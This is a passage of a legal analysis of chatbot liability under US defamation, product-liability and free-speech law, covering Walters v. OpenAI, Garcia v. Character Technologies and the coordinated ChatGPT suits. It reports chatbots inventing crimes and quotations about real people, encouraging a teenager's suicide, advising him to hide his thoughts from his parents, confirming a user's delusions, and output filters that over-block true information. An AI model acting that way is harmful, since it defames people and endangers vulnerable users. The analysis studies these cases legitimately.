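The warnings helped OpenAI on both meaning and fault. Goldman observes that if general warnings were always sufficient, there would be no more suits of this kind. Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models*, an excerpt from a longer article published in The Volokh Conspiracy, that such warnings are not always sufficient. A user may accept the risk of errors but cannot waive the rights of the person those errors defame. A newspaper that falsely called a named man a criminal could not escape liability by printing on its front page that some of its stories may be wrong.

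Volokh's position is more convincing for general warnings than for specific ones. A notice under every answer gives the reader no reason to doubt any particular answer, but a reply that the system cannot open a document gives a strong reason to doubt its summary of that document two messages later. Cason relied on both kinds of warning, so her ruling doesn't show whether the general notice under the text box would have been enough by itself.

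The Munich court that ruled on AI Overviews held that users' ability to check the links did not excuse Google. The result differs from *Walters* partly because Riehl had the real complaint in front of him, while someone searching for an unfamiliar shop had nothing comparable. The German publishers also wanted an order to stop, which does not require carelessness, while Walters wanted money. But the courts also disagreed in principle about who should bear the risk that a reader will not check. Adams left that question open, declining to consider Google's disclaimers because she had no evidence of which warnings the readers of the false statements had seen.

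### Liability after notice

Volokh (2023), in *Large Libel Models?*, argues that AI companies can already be liable for defamation in two ways, one of which depends on notice. A person writes to the company, identifies the false statement and explains why it is false. If the company then does nothing and the system repeats the statement, the company's employees have knowingly let the falsehood continue. That can amount to actual malice, so even a public figure can bring such a claim.

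Under this approach the developer is in a similar position to the bookshop, but the bookshop can take the book off the shelf, while a developer often has no stored sentence to delete. The patterns in a model's weights that connect the accountant's name with fraud also help it write accurate sentences about accountants and fraud, and the model may word the accusation in many ways. Retraining the model is expensive and may not remove the accusation. Researchers have methods for editing individual facts, but an edit can disturb related knowledge or fail when a user rewords the question.

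A filter on the output is easier to implement, but it can easily block too much. ChatGPT once falsely described Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as having gone to prison for bribery that he had helped to expose. Late in 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write his name. The filter stopped the libel, but it also blocked the true account of his conduct and any mention of other people called Brian Hood.

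Dishonest complaints are a further problem. The appeals court in *Zeran* rejected notice-based liability for web hosts partly because a host would find it easier to remove a post than to investigate it. A developer has the same incentive, so a fraudster could use a false complaint to hide a real conviction. A good correction may also have to be narrow. Grybniak has reason to object to a claim that a court found him liable for fraud, but a filter that removed every mention of fraud would also hide the fact that the Commission accused him of it.

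These objections favour a limited duty. A developer could ask for evidence, such as a court record, and then take reasonable steps to prevent the specific accusation and close variants of it. It would not have to guarantee that the accusation never reappears.

### Liability for the design

Volokh's other route is negligent design. A private claimant would argue that the developer left out a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. The best example is a safeguard against invented quotations. The *Columbia Journalism Review* reports that in March 2023 ChatGPT gave Volokh a fabricated quotation, attributed to Reuters, to support a statement that a public figure had pleaded guilty to wire fraud. Software can check whether a quotation appears in the source the model names and withhold it if it does not.

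Volokh recognises that judges and juries would have to decide which designs are feasible, as they already do for cars and medicines, and that liability would attract unsound claims as well as sound ones. In a review for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship, John Goldberg of Harvard accepted most of the analysis. Volokh's post *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"* quotes Goldberg as agreeing that AI companies are much more exposed to liability than traditional platforms, but adding that the prospects for liability are in some ways "less grim" than Volokh supposes.

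In their 2023 article, Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley oppose blanket immunity for developers but see many obstacles to holding them liable. They urge courts to consider which designs a ruling would reward. A notice rule, for example, makes developers liable only for false accusations they know about, which gives them a reason not to search their own logs, much as *Cubby* gave online services a reason not to read what they carried. A design rule removes that incentive because a claimant can ask why the company never looked. However, a developer might respond to a design rule by making its chatbot refuse all questions about private people.

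### The invented crime under both rules

Suppose that in March a user asks a chatbot about an accountant, and the chatbot invents a fraud conviction. The user forwards the answer, and three of the accountant's clients leave. The accountant finds out in April and sends the developer the answer and a clean criminal record check. In May the chatbot gives another user the same answer, and a fourth client leaves.

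The accountant can probably prove everything except fault fairly easily. The answer makes a false factual claim about a named person, the users received it, and the former clients can explain why they left. The forwarding does not necessarily protect the developer, because a publisher can be liable for repetition it should have expected.

If notice is the only basis for fault, the accountant recovers nothing for the three clients who left before April. The claim for the fourth client is much stronger if the letter reached people who could act on it and they made no reasonable attempt to block the accusation. If the developer installed a sensible filter that missed the accusation because the model wrote "embezzlement" instead of "fraud", the accountant would probably lose that claim too.

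Under a design rule, the accountant can also claim for the first three clients. An expert would have to identify a missing safeguard, such as a check that stops the system from attributing a crime to a named person unless a retrieved source supports it. That check would have caught this answer, since no page contained the accusation. The developer would reply that the check costs money, slows answers and suppresses some true statements about convictions that appear only in court files. In 2023 OpenAI could also argue that its chatbot had no internet access, but that argument is less useful to a developer whose chatbot can now search the web.

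If the accountant were running for Congress, they would need to show that someone at the company knew the accusation was false or had serious doubts about it, not just that the design was careless. The April letter would then be their most important evidence, and they would almost certainly recover nothing for the March losses.

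## Product manufacturer in the United States: is a chatbot a product, and when is it defective?

Defamation law does not help the family in the encouraged suicide case, because the chatbot made no false statement about the teenager. The family's complaint is that the developer released something dangerous. American product liability law deals with such complaints, and it could spare the family from proving that the developer was careless. They would still have to prove that the chatbot had a defect and that the defect caused the death. A court would first have to accept that a chatbot is a product.

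### Things, services and ideas

Judges developed strict product liability for mass-produced goods. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, a commentary on California law, traces the doctrine to a 1944 case about a Coca-Cola bottle. Justice Roger Traynor argued in a separate opinion that a manufacturer can guard against hazards that the public cannot, and can treat insurance against them as a cost of doing business. The California Supreme Court adopted strict liability in 1963, and most other states followed.

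Courts usually start from section 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute. It defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way. Services do not qualify. A service provider usually deals directly with each customer, so an injured customer can more easily prove negligence.

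A chatbot does not fit neatly into either category, product or service. It is intangible, typically runs on the developer's computers, answers each user differently and changes whenever the developer updates it. In those respects it is a service, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT "a software-based service" in its court filings, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). But it also reaches hundreds of millions of people who never deal with anyone at the company, which is the situation that worried Traynor. In a student commentary, *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian writes that courts have typically viewed software as a service, but the ruling cited for this is a 1984 California decision about taxing software on punch cards, which is weak support for a rule about injuries.

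A more serious objection is that product law does not cover ideas. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked with the help of *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. They sued the publisher, arguing among other things that the book was a defective product. The Ninth Circuit rejected that argument, holding that product law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The court reasoned that the threat of liability without fault could discourage authors from sharing what they know.

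Ten years earlier the same court had treated an aeronautical chart as a product. *Aetna Casualty & Surety v. Jeppesen* (1981) arose from an airliner's crash on its approach to Las Vegas. The chart's figures were accurate, but it was misleading because its overhead and side views of the approach looked as if they shared a scale when they did not. The judges in *Winter* reconciled the two cases by comparing a chart to a compass, since pilots use both as technical instruments, and the mushroom guide to a book about how to use a compass. They added that software might also be a product if it fails to yield the result it was designed for.

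A second chart case, *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), makes it harder for developers to blame their training data. The Ninth Circuit upheld a verdict against Jeppesen over a chart that accurately reproduced a flawed government landing procedure. Jeppesen had turned the government's information into its own product and was liable for the result.

A chatbot can resemble either the chart or the book, depending on its use. A nurse who asks one to convert a drug dose relies on it as an instrument. The teenager in the encouraged-suicide case was affected by the meaning of words, as the reader of a novel might be. Unlike a novel, however, a chatbot can remember its user and reply at any hour.

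### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The fullest American ruling on this question so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from a federal court in Florida. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app on which users talk to chatbots that play fictional people, celebrities or professionals. According to the complaint, Sewell Setzer III downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14 and the app was rated for ages 12 and over. He talked mostly to chatbots based on *Game of Thrones* characters, and some of the conversations were sexual. Within months he was spending more time alone and had left a school basketball team. A therapist who did not know about the app diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. He found it five days later and wrote to one of the chatbots that he could come home to her right then. The chatbot urged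 him to, and he killed himself moments later.

His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google, where the founders had previously developed a similar model. On 21 May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims continue, without deciding whether the allegations were true.

Conway began with rulings that favoured the company, in which courts had refused to treat video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* materials as products when claimants blamed them for inspiring violence. But a Florida trial court had accepted a product claim against the ride-hailing company Lyft from a man who said that its app had distracted the driver who hit him. That claim concerned the app itself, and Conway likewise held that Character.AI was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

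She classified the sexual conversations and the remarks about suicide as content. Her design category covered the failure to confirm users' ages, the lack of a way to report problems, the Characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", so the product claims could proceed.

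That last step is the weakest part of the ruling. Almost any harmful sentence from a chatbot depends on some design choice, so the reasoning could turn every complaint about words into one about design. The mannerisms also show how hard it is to separate the two, since the Characters seemed human partly because their text included stuttering and "Uhm". Hilbert cites *Garcia* as treating an entire chatbot as a product, but Conway's holding was narrower.

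In the same order, Conway accepted that Character Technologies owed a duty of care, because it had released an app that created a foreseeable risk it could control. She also let Garcia argue that Google was a component manufacturer. Under Florida law, a company that supplies a part is liable if the part was defective, or if the company substantially participated in integrating it into a product and the integration made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology to the underlying model and provided computing services fitted to the startup's needs. By the same logic, a developer that helps a deployer build a companion app on its model could share liability for the app. A developer that only makes general technology public is in a safer position, because Conway did not regard that as supplying a component.

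The parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed the holding. Other judges may follow Conway's order but do not have to. Eric Goldman's blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* warns that early victories like this may give claimants "false hope", but also suggests that lawsuits could "extinguish the AI industry".

### The line between design and content

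Conway took her distinction partly from suits against social media companies. Claimants in those suits have tried to avoid Section 230 by challenging features that work the same way whatever the posts contain, such as endless scrolling, autoplay and late-night notifications.

Judges have disagreed about whether such features are products. In 2023 the federal judge handling many of these suits in California declined to decide whether whole platforms are products and instead examined the features one at a time. The judge found that parental controls, limits on session length and beauty filters were among the features that could qualify. In the same year a state judge in Los Angeles held that platforms are services because they are intangible. She thought negligence law suited a new technology better than product law, which judges had developed for the problems of another era. Another state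 judge, in a case about fentanyl sales on Snapchat, called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims continue.

In March 2026, the jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed a young user. According to Hilbert, the jurors also awarded punitive damages and found "malice, oppression, or fraud". The product claims never reached the jury, as SCOCAblog points out, because of the Los Angeles ruling. The verdict therefore shows that jurors will find a company negligent in designing an app, but not that an app is a product. Both companies said they would appeal, according to Platformer's *Can you have child safety and Section 230, too?*.

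Platformer also describes a dispute about whether design can be separated from content. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, imagines an Instagram on which every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would become addicted to it, even with the same endless feed and notifications, and concludes that the content does the harm. Casey Newton, who writes Platformer, instead imagines keeping the harmful posts but turning off autoplay and notifications and making people tap a button for each post. He thinks fewer people would be harmed. Newton's version is more useful to a court, because a design can be dangerous even if it is harmless with some content.

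The line between design and content is harder to draw for chatbots, because the company's own system writes the words. Hilbert observes that when a chatbot encourages a suicidal person, "the speech is the harm", and that the law lacks a clear basis for separating product from speech in such a case. Age checks, time limits, unprompted messages and the storage of personal details from earlier chats still count as design, since they are easy to describe without referring to what the chatbot says. A demand that the chatbot never express sympathy for suicide concerns content.

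Many of the most useful safeguards fall in between. A filter that detects talk of suicide and ends the conversation has to analyse words, but only to trigger a response, as a smoke alarm analyses air. A court that wanted to keep Conway's distinction could treat the missing filter as a design defect without deciding which ideas the chatbot may express. The developer would object that stopping a conversation because of its subject restricts speech, but that argument bears more on the free-speech defence than on product status.

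Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, notes that when features are examined separately, a claimant can get past a motion to dismiss without winning the general argument about software. A company that eventually wins may therefore first have to hand over its internal tests and risk assessments.

### Two tests for a defective design

A chatbot serves everyone from the same model, so liability for an error in making one unit rarely applies, and claims concern the design or the warnings. California uses two tests for a design defect, and a claimant can rely on either.

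Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product performs less safely than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Jurors decide what minimum level of safety users assume and compare it with what happened. No expert has to propose a better design. In 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the test to cases in which jurors' everyday experience is enough to judge the design, so the test rarely applies to a machine's internal engineering.

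The risk-utility test, which California courts call risk-benefit, requires more evidence. The jury compares the design with an alternative and considers whether the alternative was technically feasible at the time, what it would have cost, how much danger it would have removed and which useful qualities it would have sacrificed. Under the Restatement, the claimant must ordinarily prove that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, the claimant need only show that the design caused the injury, and the manufacturer must then prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This difference matters a great deal in a claim against an AI company, because the company holds most of the evidence about what it could have built.

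### The encouraged suicide under both tests

In the suit against OpenAI that Ayanian describes, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, rely on the consumer-expectations test. They can argue that people know chatbots make mistakes, but no ordinary parent or teenager expects one to present suicide as a reasonable way out.

The developer can reply that the test doesn't suit a product that behaves differently for everyone, which is why the Los Angeles judge rejected it for social media. One person uses a chatbot to correct spelling and another to talk about loneliness, so there may be no single ordinary use. That argument is good for many features but poor here, because users can disagree about everything else a chatbot is for and still expect it not to encourage a child's suicide. The developer's better argument is that jurors cannot judge from everyday experience how reliably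 a model can avoid such responses, and should hear experts under the other test.

Under the risk-utility test, the family's lawyers would have to choose their alternative design carefully. If they argued that the developer should have trained the model differently, they might struggle to tie a particular answer to a particular design decision. National Law Review illustrates this difficulty by quoting Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that when a generative system does something, "we have no idea, at a specific or precise level", why it makes its choices. An expert who cannot say which change in training would have prevented the replies has not shown that a safer design was available.

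The developer's choices about the system around the model are easier to challenge. In a motion accompanying the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), the lawyers behind the coordinated suits against OpenAI allege that ChatGPT was defective because it stored intimate personal details between conversations, imitated human empathy, agreed too readily with users' emotions, pressed them to keep talking and was available around the clock. A jury can understand alternatives to each of these without knowing how a neural network works.

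Every alternative design has drawbacks. Memory lets a chatbot help with a long project, and constant availability is valuable to a lonely person at night. A system that ends a conversation at the first mention of suicide would cut off a novelist, a worried friend and a person in distress who might otherwise have accepted a helpline number. Alerting parents could endanger a teenager whose parents are causing the distress. The family's strongest proposal is probably a limited one for minors, with an age check, a less affectionate manner, a cap on daily use and a transfer to a human counsellor after repeated warning signs. Adults would lose little except some privacy in the age check, and the counsellors would be the main expense.

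The family would then have to show that this design would probably have made a difference. Months of daily conversations help their case, because the safeguards would have had many chances to work. If the teenager had talked to the chatbot only once, the developer could argue that no reasonable filter would have acted in time.

### Failure to warn

A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn adequately of a danger that users would not recognise themselves. In the encouraged suicide case, the family would argue that the developer should have warned parents that long emotional conversations could worsen a child's thoughts of suicide.

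The difficulty with a failure-to-warn claim is usually causation. Under the Florida cases that Conway applied, a claimant loses if they did not read the product's warning or already knew the risk. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers. Character Technologies' founders objected that she had not shown a habit of reading software warnings or restricting her son's access to technology. Conway held that she did not have to show this at the start of the case.

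This claim is likely to become harder to win. In 2023 few parents had heard that a chatbot might encourage suicide. After the publicity of 2025 and 2026, a developer can argue that a parent already knew of the risk, although a parent who has seen the news may still not know how their own child is using a chatbot.

### The user's own act as the cause

The most natural defence in a suicide case is that the person who died made the decision. Courts have long been reluctant to hold anyone liable for another's suicide unless they had custody of the person, as a hospital might. In Raine's case, OpenAI argued in November 2025 that the boy's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions (Kang, 2025, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*). It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*). The family's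 lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that ChatGPT had also advised him not to tell his parents about his suicidal thoughts.

If OpenAI's figure is right, it helps both sides. It is evidence that the company built a safeguard that worked as planned, but also that the system detected danger more than 100 times while the conversations continued. A jury might wonder why the response never became stronger.

Misuse does not automatically defeat a product claim, because manufacturers have to allow for reasonably foreseeable misuse. OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of its weekly users show signs of psychosis or mania. Hilbert multiplies that by 900 million users to get 630,000 people a week. The estimate doesn't show whether ChatGPT caused those symptoms, but it makes it difficult to argue that vulnerable users are unforeseeable. In California the family would have to show that the defect was a substantial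 factor in the death, though not the only one. A history of depression would reduce the chatbot's share of the causation but not necessarily eliminate it.

### The suits against OpenAI

Most of these arguments are now before one court. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate the California suits over ChatGPT, and listed 12 of them, including the Raine case. OpenAI supported the request, while Raine's father and a bank acting for another victim's estate opposed it. Although the proceeding is called the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Murphy did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product. He ruled only that the suits were complex and belonged together, and he paused further challenges to the complaints until a judge could take charge of the group.

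The coordinated suits against OpenAI in San Francisco had grown to 33 by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest comes from the father of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. He alleges that conversations with ChatGPT led his son to believe that a person of his character was bound to suffer, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* reports. No judge in the coordinated cases appears to have ruled yet on whether ChatGPT is a product.

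The bank's suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. The claimants allege that ChatGPT confirmed his delusions that she was spying on him and had tried to kill him. Her estate is suing in the state court, and his estate filed separately in federal court. OpenAI asked the federal judge, Richard Seeborg, to dismiss or pause the federal suit because of the state one, but he refused on 13 April 2026. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he reasoned that a court could find that ChatGPT encouraged harm to others without deciding whether it encouraged self-harm. His ruling did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

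Suzanne Adams' case nevertheless shows why claimants want chatbots classified as products. Her estate does not allege that she relied on anything ChatGPT told her, and she had no contract with OpenAI. In both California and Florida, strict product liability covers bystanders whom a defect foreseeably injures, so her estate can bring that claim without showing reliance or a contract.

OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss three of the suits over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that ChatGPT "can't be considered a product, much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. These cases are a better test than *Garcia* of how broadly courts will treat chatbots as products, because OpenAI says that the gunman received only factual information.

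State governments have largely avoided the question of whether a chatbot is a product by suing over what OpenAI told the public. On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits, following one by Florida in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, the main charge is that the company made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents. The states point to OpenAI's age rating for its app, to guardrails that users could easily get around, and to cases where ChatGPT allegedly encouraged delusions or failed to discourage suicide. Several complaints also cover the collection of children's data, and Iowa's includes a separate count about the testing of autonomous agents.

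A misleading promise of safety can be unlawful whether it concerns a product or a service, so the states need section 19 less than the families do. But a developer that promised less would be harder to sue this way. The New Mexico attorney general won a similar case against Meta in March 2026, when a jury found that the company had misled users about the safety of its platform.

### Scholars and the AI LEAD Act

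Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, is among the leading advocates of product liability for AI. Her work on online marketplaces starts from the economic idea that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For a chatbot, that is usually the developer, because users cannot inspect the model and the developer can protect all of them with one change to the system.

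*Bots Behaving Badly* (2023), by Nina Brown, a media law scholar at Syracuse University, applies product law to chatbots' false statements. Brown would have courts consider whether the developer designed the system with reasonable safeguards against defamation, rather than look for a speaker's state of mind. The result for the accountant with the invented conviction would be much the same as under Volokh's proposal for negligent design.

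Critics have several objections to treating chatbots as products. The warning in *Winter* about discouraging authors also applies to developers, since a developer might make its chatbot refuse to discuss mushrooms at all. Product law has traditionally focused on injuries to people and property, which is a bigger obstacle for Brown's proposal than for claims over suicides. The Los Angeles judge's preference for negligence suggests another objection, that judges can deal with careless design without deciding what a product is. That is largely true where claimants must prove a reasonable alternative design anyway. The product label matters more in California, where it moves the burden of proof to the manufacturer, and for bystanders like Suzanne Adams, because a developer might argue that it owed them no duty of care.

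Congress could remove the uncertainty by passing the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. The bill would declare AI systems to be products and create a federal claim for harm from defective design, inadequate warnings or broken express promises. Individuals, state attorneys general and the federal government could sue. A deployer that substantially changed a system could be liable as its developer, and developers could not use their terms of service to avoid liability. The bill's definition of harm includes psychological and reputational injury, so it would help Brown's claimants as well as the families. Claimants would still have to prove a defect and causation. At the end of October 2026, Hilbert noted that American courts still had no unifying federal legislation.

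### The planned attack

If the people injured in the planned attack sued the developer whose chatbot gave the man publicly available facts, they would first struggle to show that the chatbot is a product. Their complaint is about accurate information, so *Winter* weighs against them. The chart cases help them only a little, because the chatbot's answers misled nobody, unlike Jeppesen's layout, which misled the pilots. Under *Garcia*, their complaint would have to be about the app, for example that it had no system for noticing that one user's questions together looked like preparation for violence.

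The consumer-expectations test fits poorly because the chatbot gave the man what its users expect, a correct answer. The risk-utility test is more promising. Refusing each question would deny ordinary facts to students, journalists and safety inspectors, and would hardly slow down an attacker with a search engine. A system that looks at the whole series of questions and refers it to a human reviewer would affect far fewer people, and the victims could argue that this was feasible for a company that already monitors conversations for other purposes.

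They would probably still fail on causation. If the man could have found the same facts in an afternoon, the attack would have happened even if the chatbot had had the safeguard. His deliberate crime is also an independent cause, which ordinarily relieves an earlier wrongdoer of liability unless the safeguard should have prevented that kind of crime.

Different facts could change this. If the chatbot had assembled scattered facts into a workable plan, it would have given the man something that a search engine could not. If it had encouraged him, the case would be closer to the suicide suits, and at least one claimant in the Florida State litigation alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. The developer's knowledge of the particular user would matter too. In a separate suit, a woman identified as Jane Doe alleges that a member of OpenAI's safety team restored the account of a man who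 was stalking her, although his chats named his targets and one chat was titled "Violence list expansion". If a jury believed an allegation like that, the victims of an attack could rely on ordinary negligence and would have much less need to prove that the chatbot was a product.

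## Whether chatbot output is protected speech

Even if a court decides that a chatbot is a product, its developer can still argue that a judgment against it would punish speech. The U.S. First Amendment restricts the government, not private claimants, but in *New York Times v. Sullivan* the Supreme Court treated a damages award as an exercise of state power. An award of damages to a parent who sues a developer can therefore violate the First Amendment, much as a censorship law can.

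This gives developers a reason to prefer being classed as publishers, even though publishers are answerable for what the chatbot says. A manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless, whereas a publisher is seldom liable for an accurate statement. If a reader commits a crime after reading what a publisher printed, the victims can generally hold the publisher liable only under one of a few narrow exceptions, such as incitement.

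Character Technologies made the protected-speech argument in the first motion to dismiss in the recent chatbot suits, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Courthouse News reports that the company cited failed lawsuits that blamed suicides on Ozzy Osbourne's song "Suicide Solution" and on *Dungeons & Dragons*, and wrote that "the medium makes no difference". The comparison is imperfect because the chatbot was answering one boy's messages, not recording one song for everybody as Osbourne did.

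### The company's speech

Developers' supporters often conflate three claims: that a chatbot's reply is the company's own speech, that it is the user's speech, and that users have a constitutional right to receive it even if it is nobody's speech.

Volokh, Lemley and Henderson (2023), in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output*, defend a developer's claim to speech protection by comparing the developer to someone who founds a newspaper. The founder hires reporters and sets procedures instead of writing the articles, much as the developer selects training texts and refines the model with human feedback. They admit the comparison may be too broad, because a company's hiring and spending decisions also affect what it says. They leave open whether a developer's rights extend to replies that nobody at the company could have predicted.

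Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024) that the First Amendment protects communication by someone who has constitutional rights, and that a chatbot's replies do not communicate its developer's views. The designer of the video game *Papers, Please*, in which the player is a border agent in a totalitarian state, built the software to express a message. A chatbot developer instead wants a system that can say almost anything. GPT-4 can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, although probably nobody at OpenAI knows or cares about it. If a reply happens to match an engineer's opinion, Salib considers this a coincidence, like a stopped watch showing the right time.

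Salib also argues that incorporation doesn't help, because a company's speech rights derive from those of the people in it. The model has no rights of its own either. (One federal appeals court has already declined to extend them to a talking cat.)

This argument works well for rootworms but less well for behaviour that a developer shapes on purpose, for instance by writing principles for how the model should discuss politics. That weakness in Salib's position does little to help the developer in the encouraged suicide case. If the developer trained its model to discourage suicide, it would be claiming a reply as its own message even though the reply contradicts what it wanted to say. Newspapers print opinions they reject, but an editor chooses to print them. The developer in the planned attack case has a somewhat better claim, since it was trying to produce accurate answers.

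### The user's speech

Volokh and colleagues also describe a chatbot as a tool for making speech, like the camera a bystander uses to film the police. Several appeals courts have protected such filming because it lets people communicate what they recorded. The comparison is convincing when a novelist edits a generated draft and publishes it.

Salib objects that most people prompt a chatbot to get something they had not already thought of. A person's answer does not become the asker's speech, and Salib sees no reason to treat a machine's answer differently. This objection is decisive in both test cases. The statement that suicide was a reasonable way out came from the chatbot, not the teenager, and the attacker asked for facts he lacked. Attributing the answers to the attacker would not help the developer much, because the answers would then look like part of his preparations.

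### The right to receive it

In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law under which the post office held back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee asked for it in writing. The Court relied on the addressees' rights, not the senders'. Volokh and colleagues consider readers' rights the strongest ground for protecting AI output. They argue that readers can learn from Aristotle, who has no constitutional rights, and that a state law against AI output that criticises the government would harm readers whether or not the software is a speaker.

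One objection is that a right to listen requires speech to listen to. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) compares a model's text to the crash of a falling tree, which does not become speech just because somebody hears it. The comparison is a little unfair, because a crash, unlike text, has no meaning that the hearer could agree or disagree with.

Salib accepts that listeners have rights but considers them much weaker when the speaker has none. In *Kleindienst v. Mandel* (1972), American scholars wanted to hear Ernest Mandel, a Belgian Marxist, and the Supreme Court acknowledged their interest but still let the government keep him out. However, that case involved border control, where courts defer heavily to the government, and in *Lamont* listeners' rights alone were enough to defeat a law.

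In the encouraged suicide case the listener is the victim, so the developer has to rely on the rights of its other users. Character Technologies did this in *Garcia*, arguing that the mother's demands would violate the rights of millions of users "to engage in and receive protected speech" (Law360, *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). This is a serious argument against an order banning chatbots from discussing death, but a weak one against an age check or a transfer to a human counsellor, which would leave adults' conversations almost unchanged. Listeners' rights matter more in the planned attack case, because many people have innocent reasons to want the same facts as the attacker.

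Both camps accept some restrictions on AI output and some limits on lawmakers, and they mainly disagree about how hard it should be to justify a restriction. Volokh thinks the First Amendment probably protects AI output, but in *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (2024) he accepts that existing exceptions, such as the one for defamation, still apply. Salib would leave lawmakers considerable but not unlimited discretion. A law aimed at the content of fully protected speech normally needs a compelling reason and the narrowest workable means, while courts are more lenient towards rules that burden speech only indirectly.

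### What the court in Garcia decided

On 21 May 2025 Judge Conway allowed Character Technologies to assert its users' right to receive speech in its defence (Payne, 2025, *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*). But she said that she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as speech "at this stage", so the users' right did not help the company.

The company had compared its chatbots to video-game characters, which courts protect. Conway wanted to know how the two were alike. In her view, the company had not explained why words that a language model strings together are speech.

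Conway did not hold that chatbot output falls outside the First Amendment. The company could have raised the defence again with evidence, but the case settled in January 2026. Other judges are free to disagree with the order. Davis+Gilbert, a law firm, contrasts it with *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided two days earlier, in which the judge applied the constitutional rules on fault without first requiring OpenAI to prove that ChatGPT's output is speech.

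TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, had urged Conway to wait for a factual record, arguing that a model generates text by statistical methods and without human intent. Waiting makes a lawsuit more expensive for defendants. According to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, the company argued that courts consistently dismiss claims over harmful speech at the outset. Otherwise, a small publisher might avoid a risky subject to escape the expense of a lawsuit.

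Most published criticism of the ruling concerns its possible consequences. Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, doubts that Florida could ban ChatGPT from criticising its governor, Ron DeSantis. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) calls the ruling unfortunate, and the free-speech group FIRE offered the court a brief supporting an immediate appeal. Bambauer's example is a good reason not to exclude AI output from the First Amendment altogether. But Conway did not do that, and even Salib's weaker protection for listeners would give a court grounds to reject a ban on criticising the governor.

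### Moody v. NetChoice

The Supreme Court considered a related issue in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that limited how large social networks could remove or demote users' posts. The Court sent both cases back without a final decision on the laws. But the majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it compiles a feed according to its own standards, like an editor choosing articles for an opinion page. It did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour.

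Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined the majority and wrote separately. She imagined a platform whose owners tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" content and let the tool determine what is hateful. She asked whether a human being with First Amendment rights would then have made an expressive choice, but did not answer.

Barrett was asking about removing posts. A claimant will argue that her question is even harder to answer in a developer's favour when the model writes the text, because nobody at the company has approved the sentence or even seen it. A developer could reply that it gives its model much more detailed instructions than Barrett's hypothetical platform gave its tool. Hilbert describes a stricter test that other scholars have proposed, under which words count as speech only if the speaker knows what they are when speaking them. No developer could pass that test, but neither could a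 radio station that broadcasts live calls, so courts are unlikely to adopt it in that form.

In early August 2026, a federal court in San Jose considered related questions when it denied motions by several large technology companies in a dispute over algorithmic feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the ruling, describes it as protecting decisions to block speech but not decisions to recommend it. A chatbot that tells people what they want to hear resembles a recommendation feed in that both follow the user's preferences. But the chatbot also composes the words, so the ruling doesn't settle whether its output is protected speech.

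### Incitement and help with a crime

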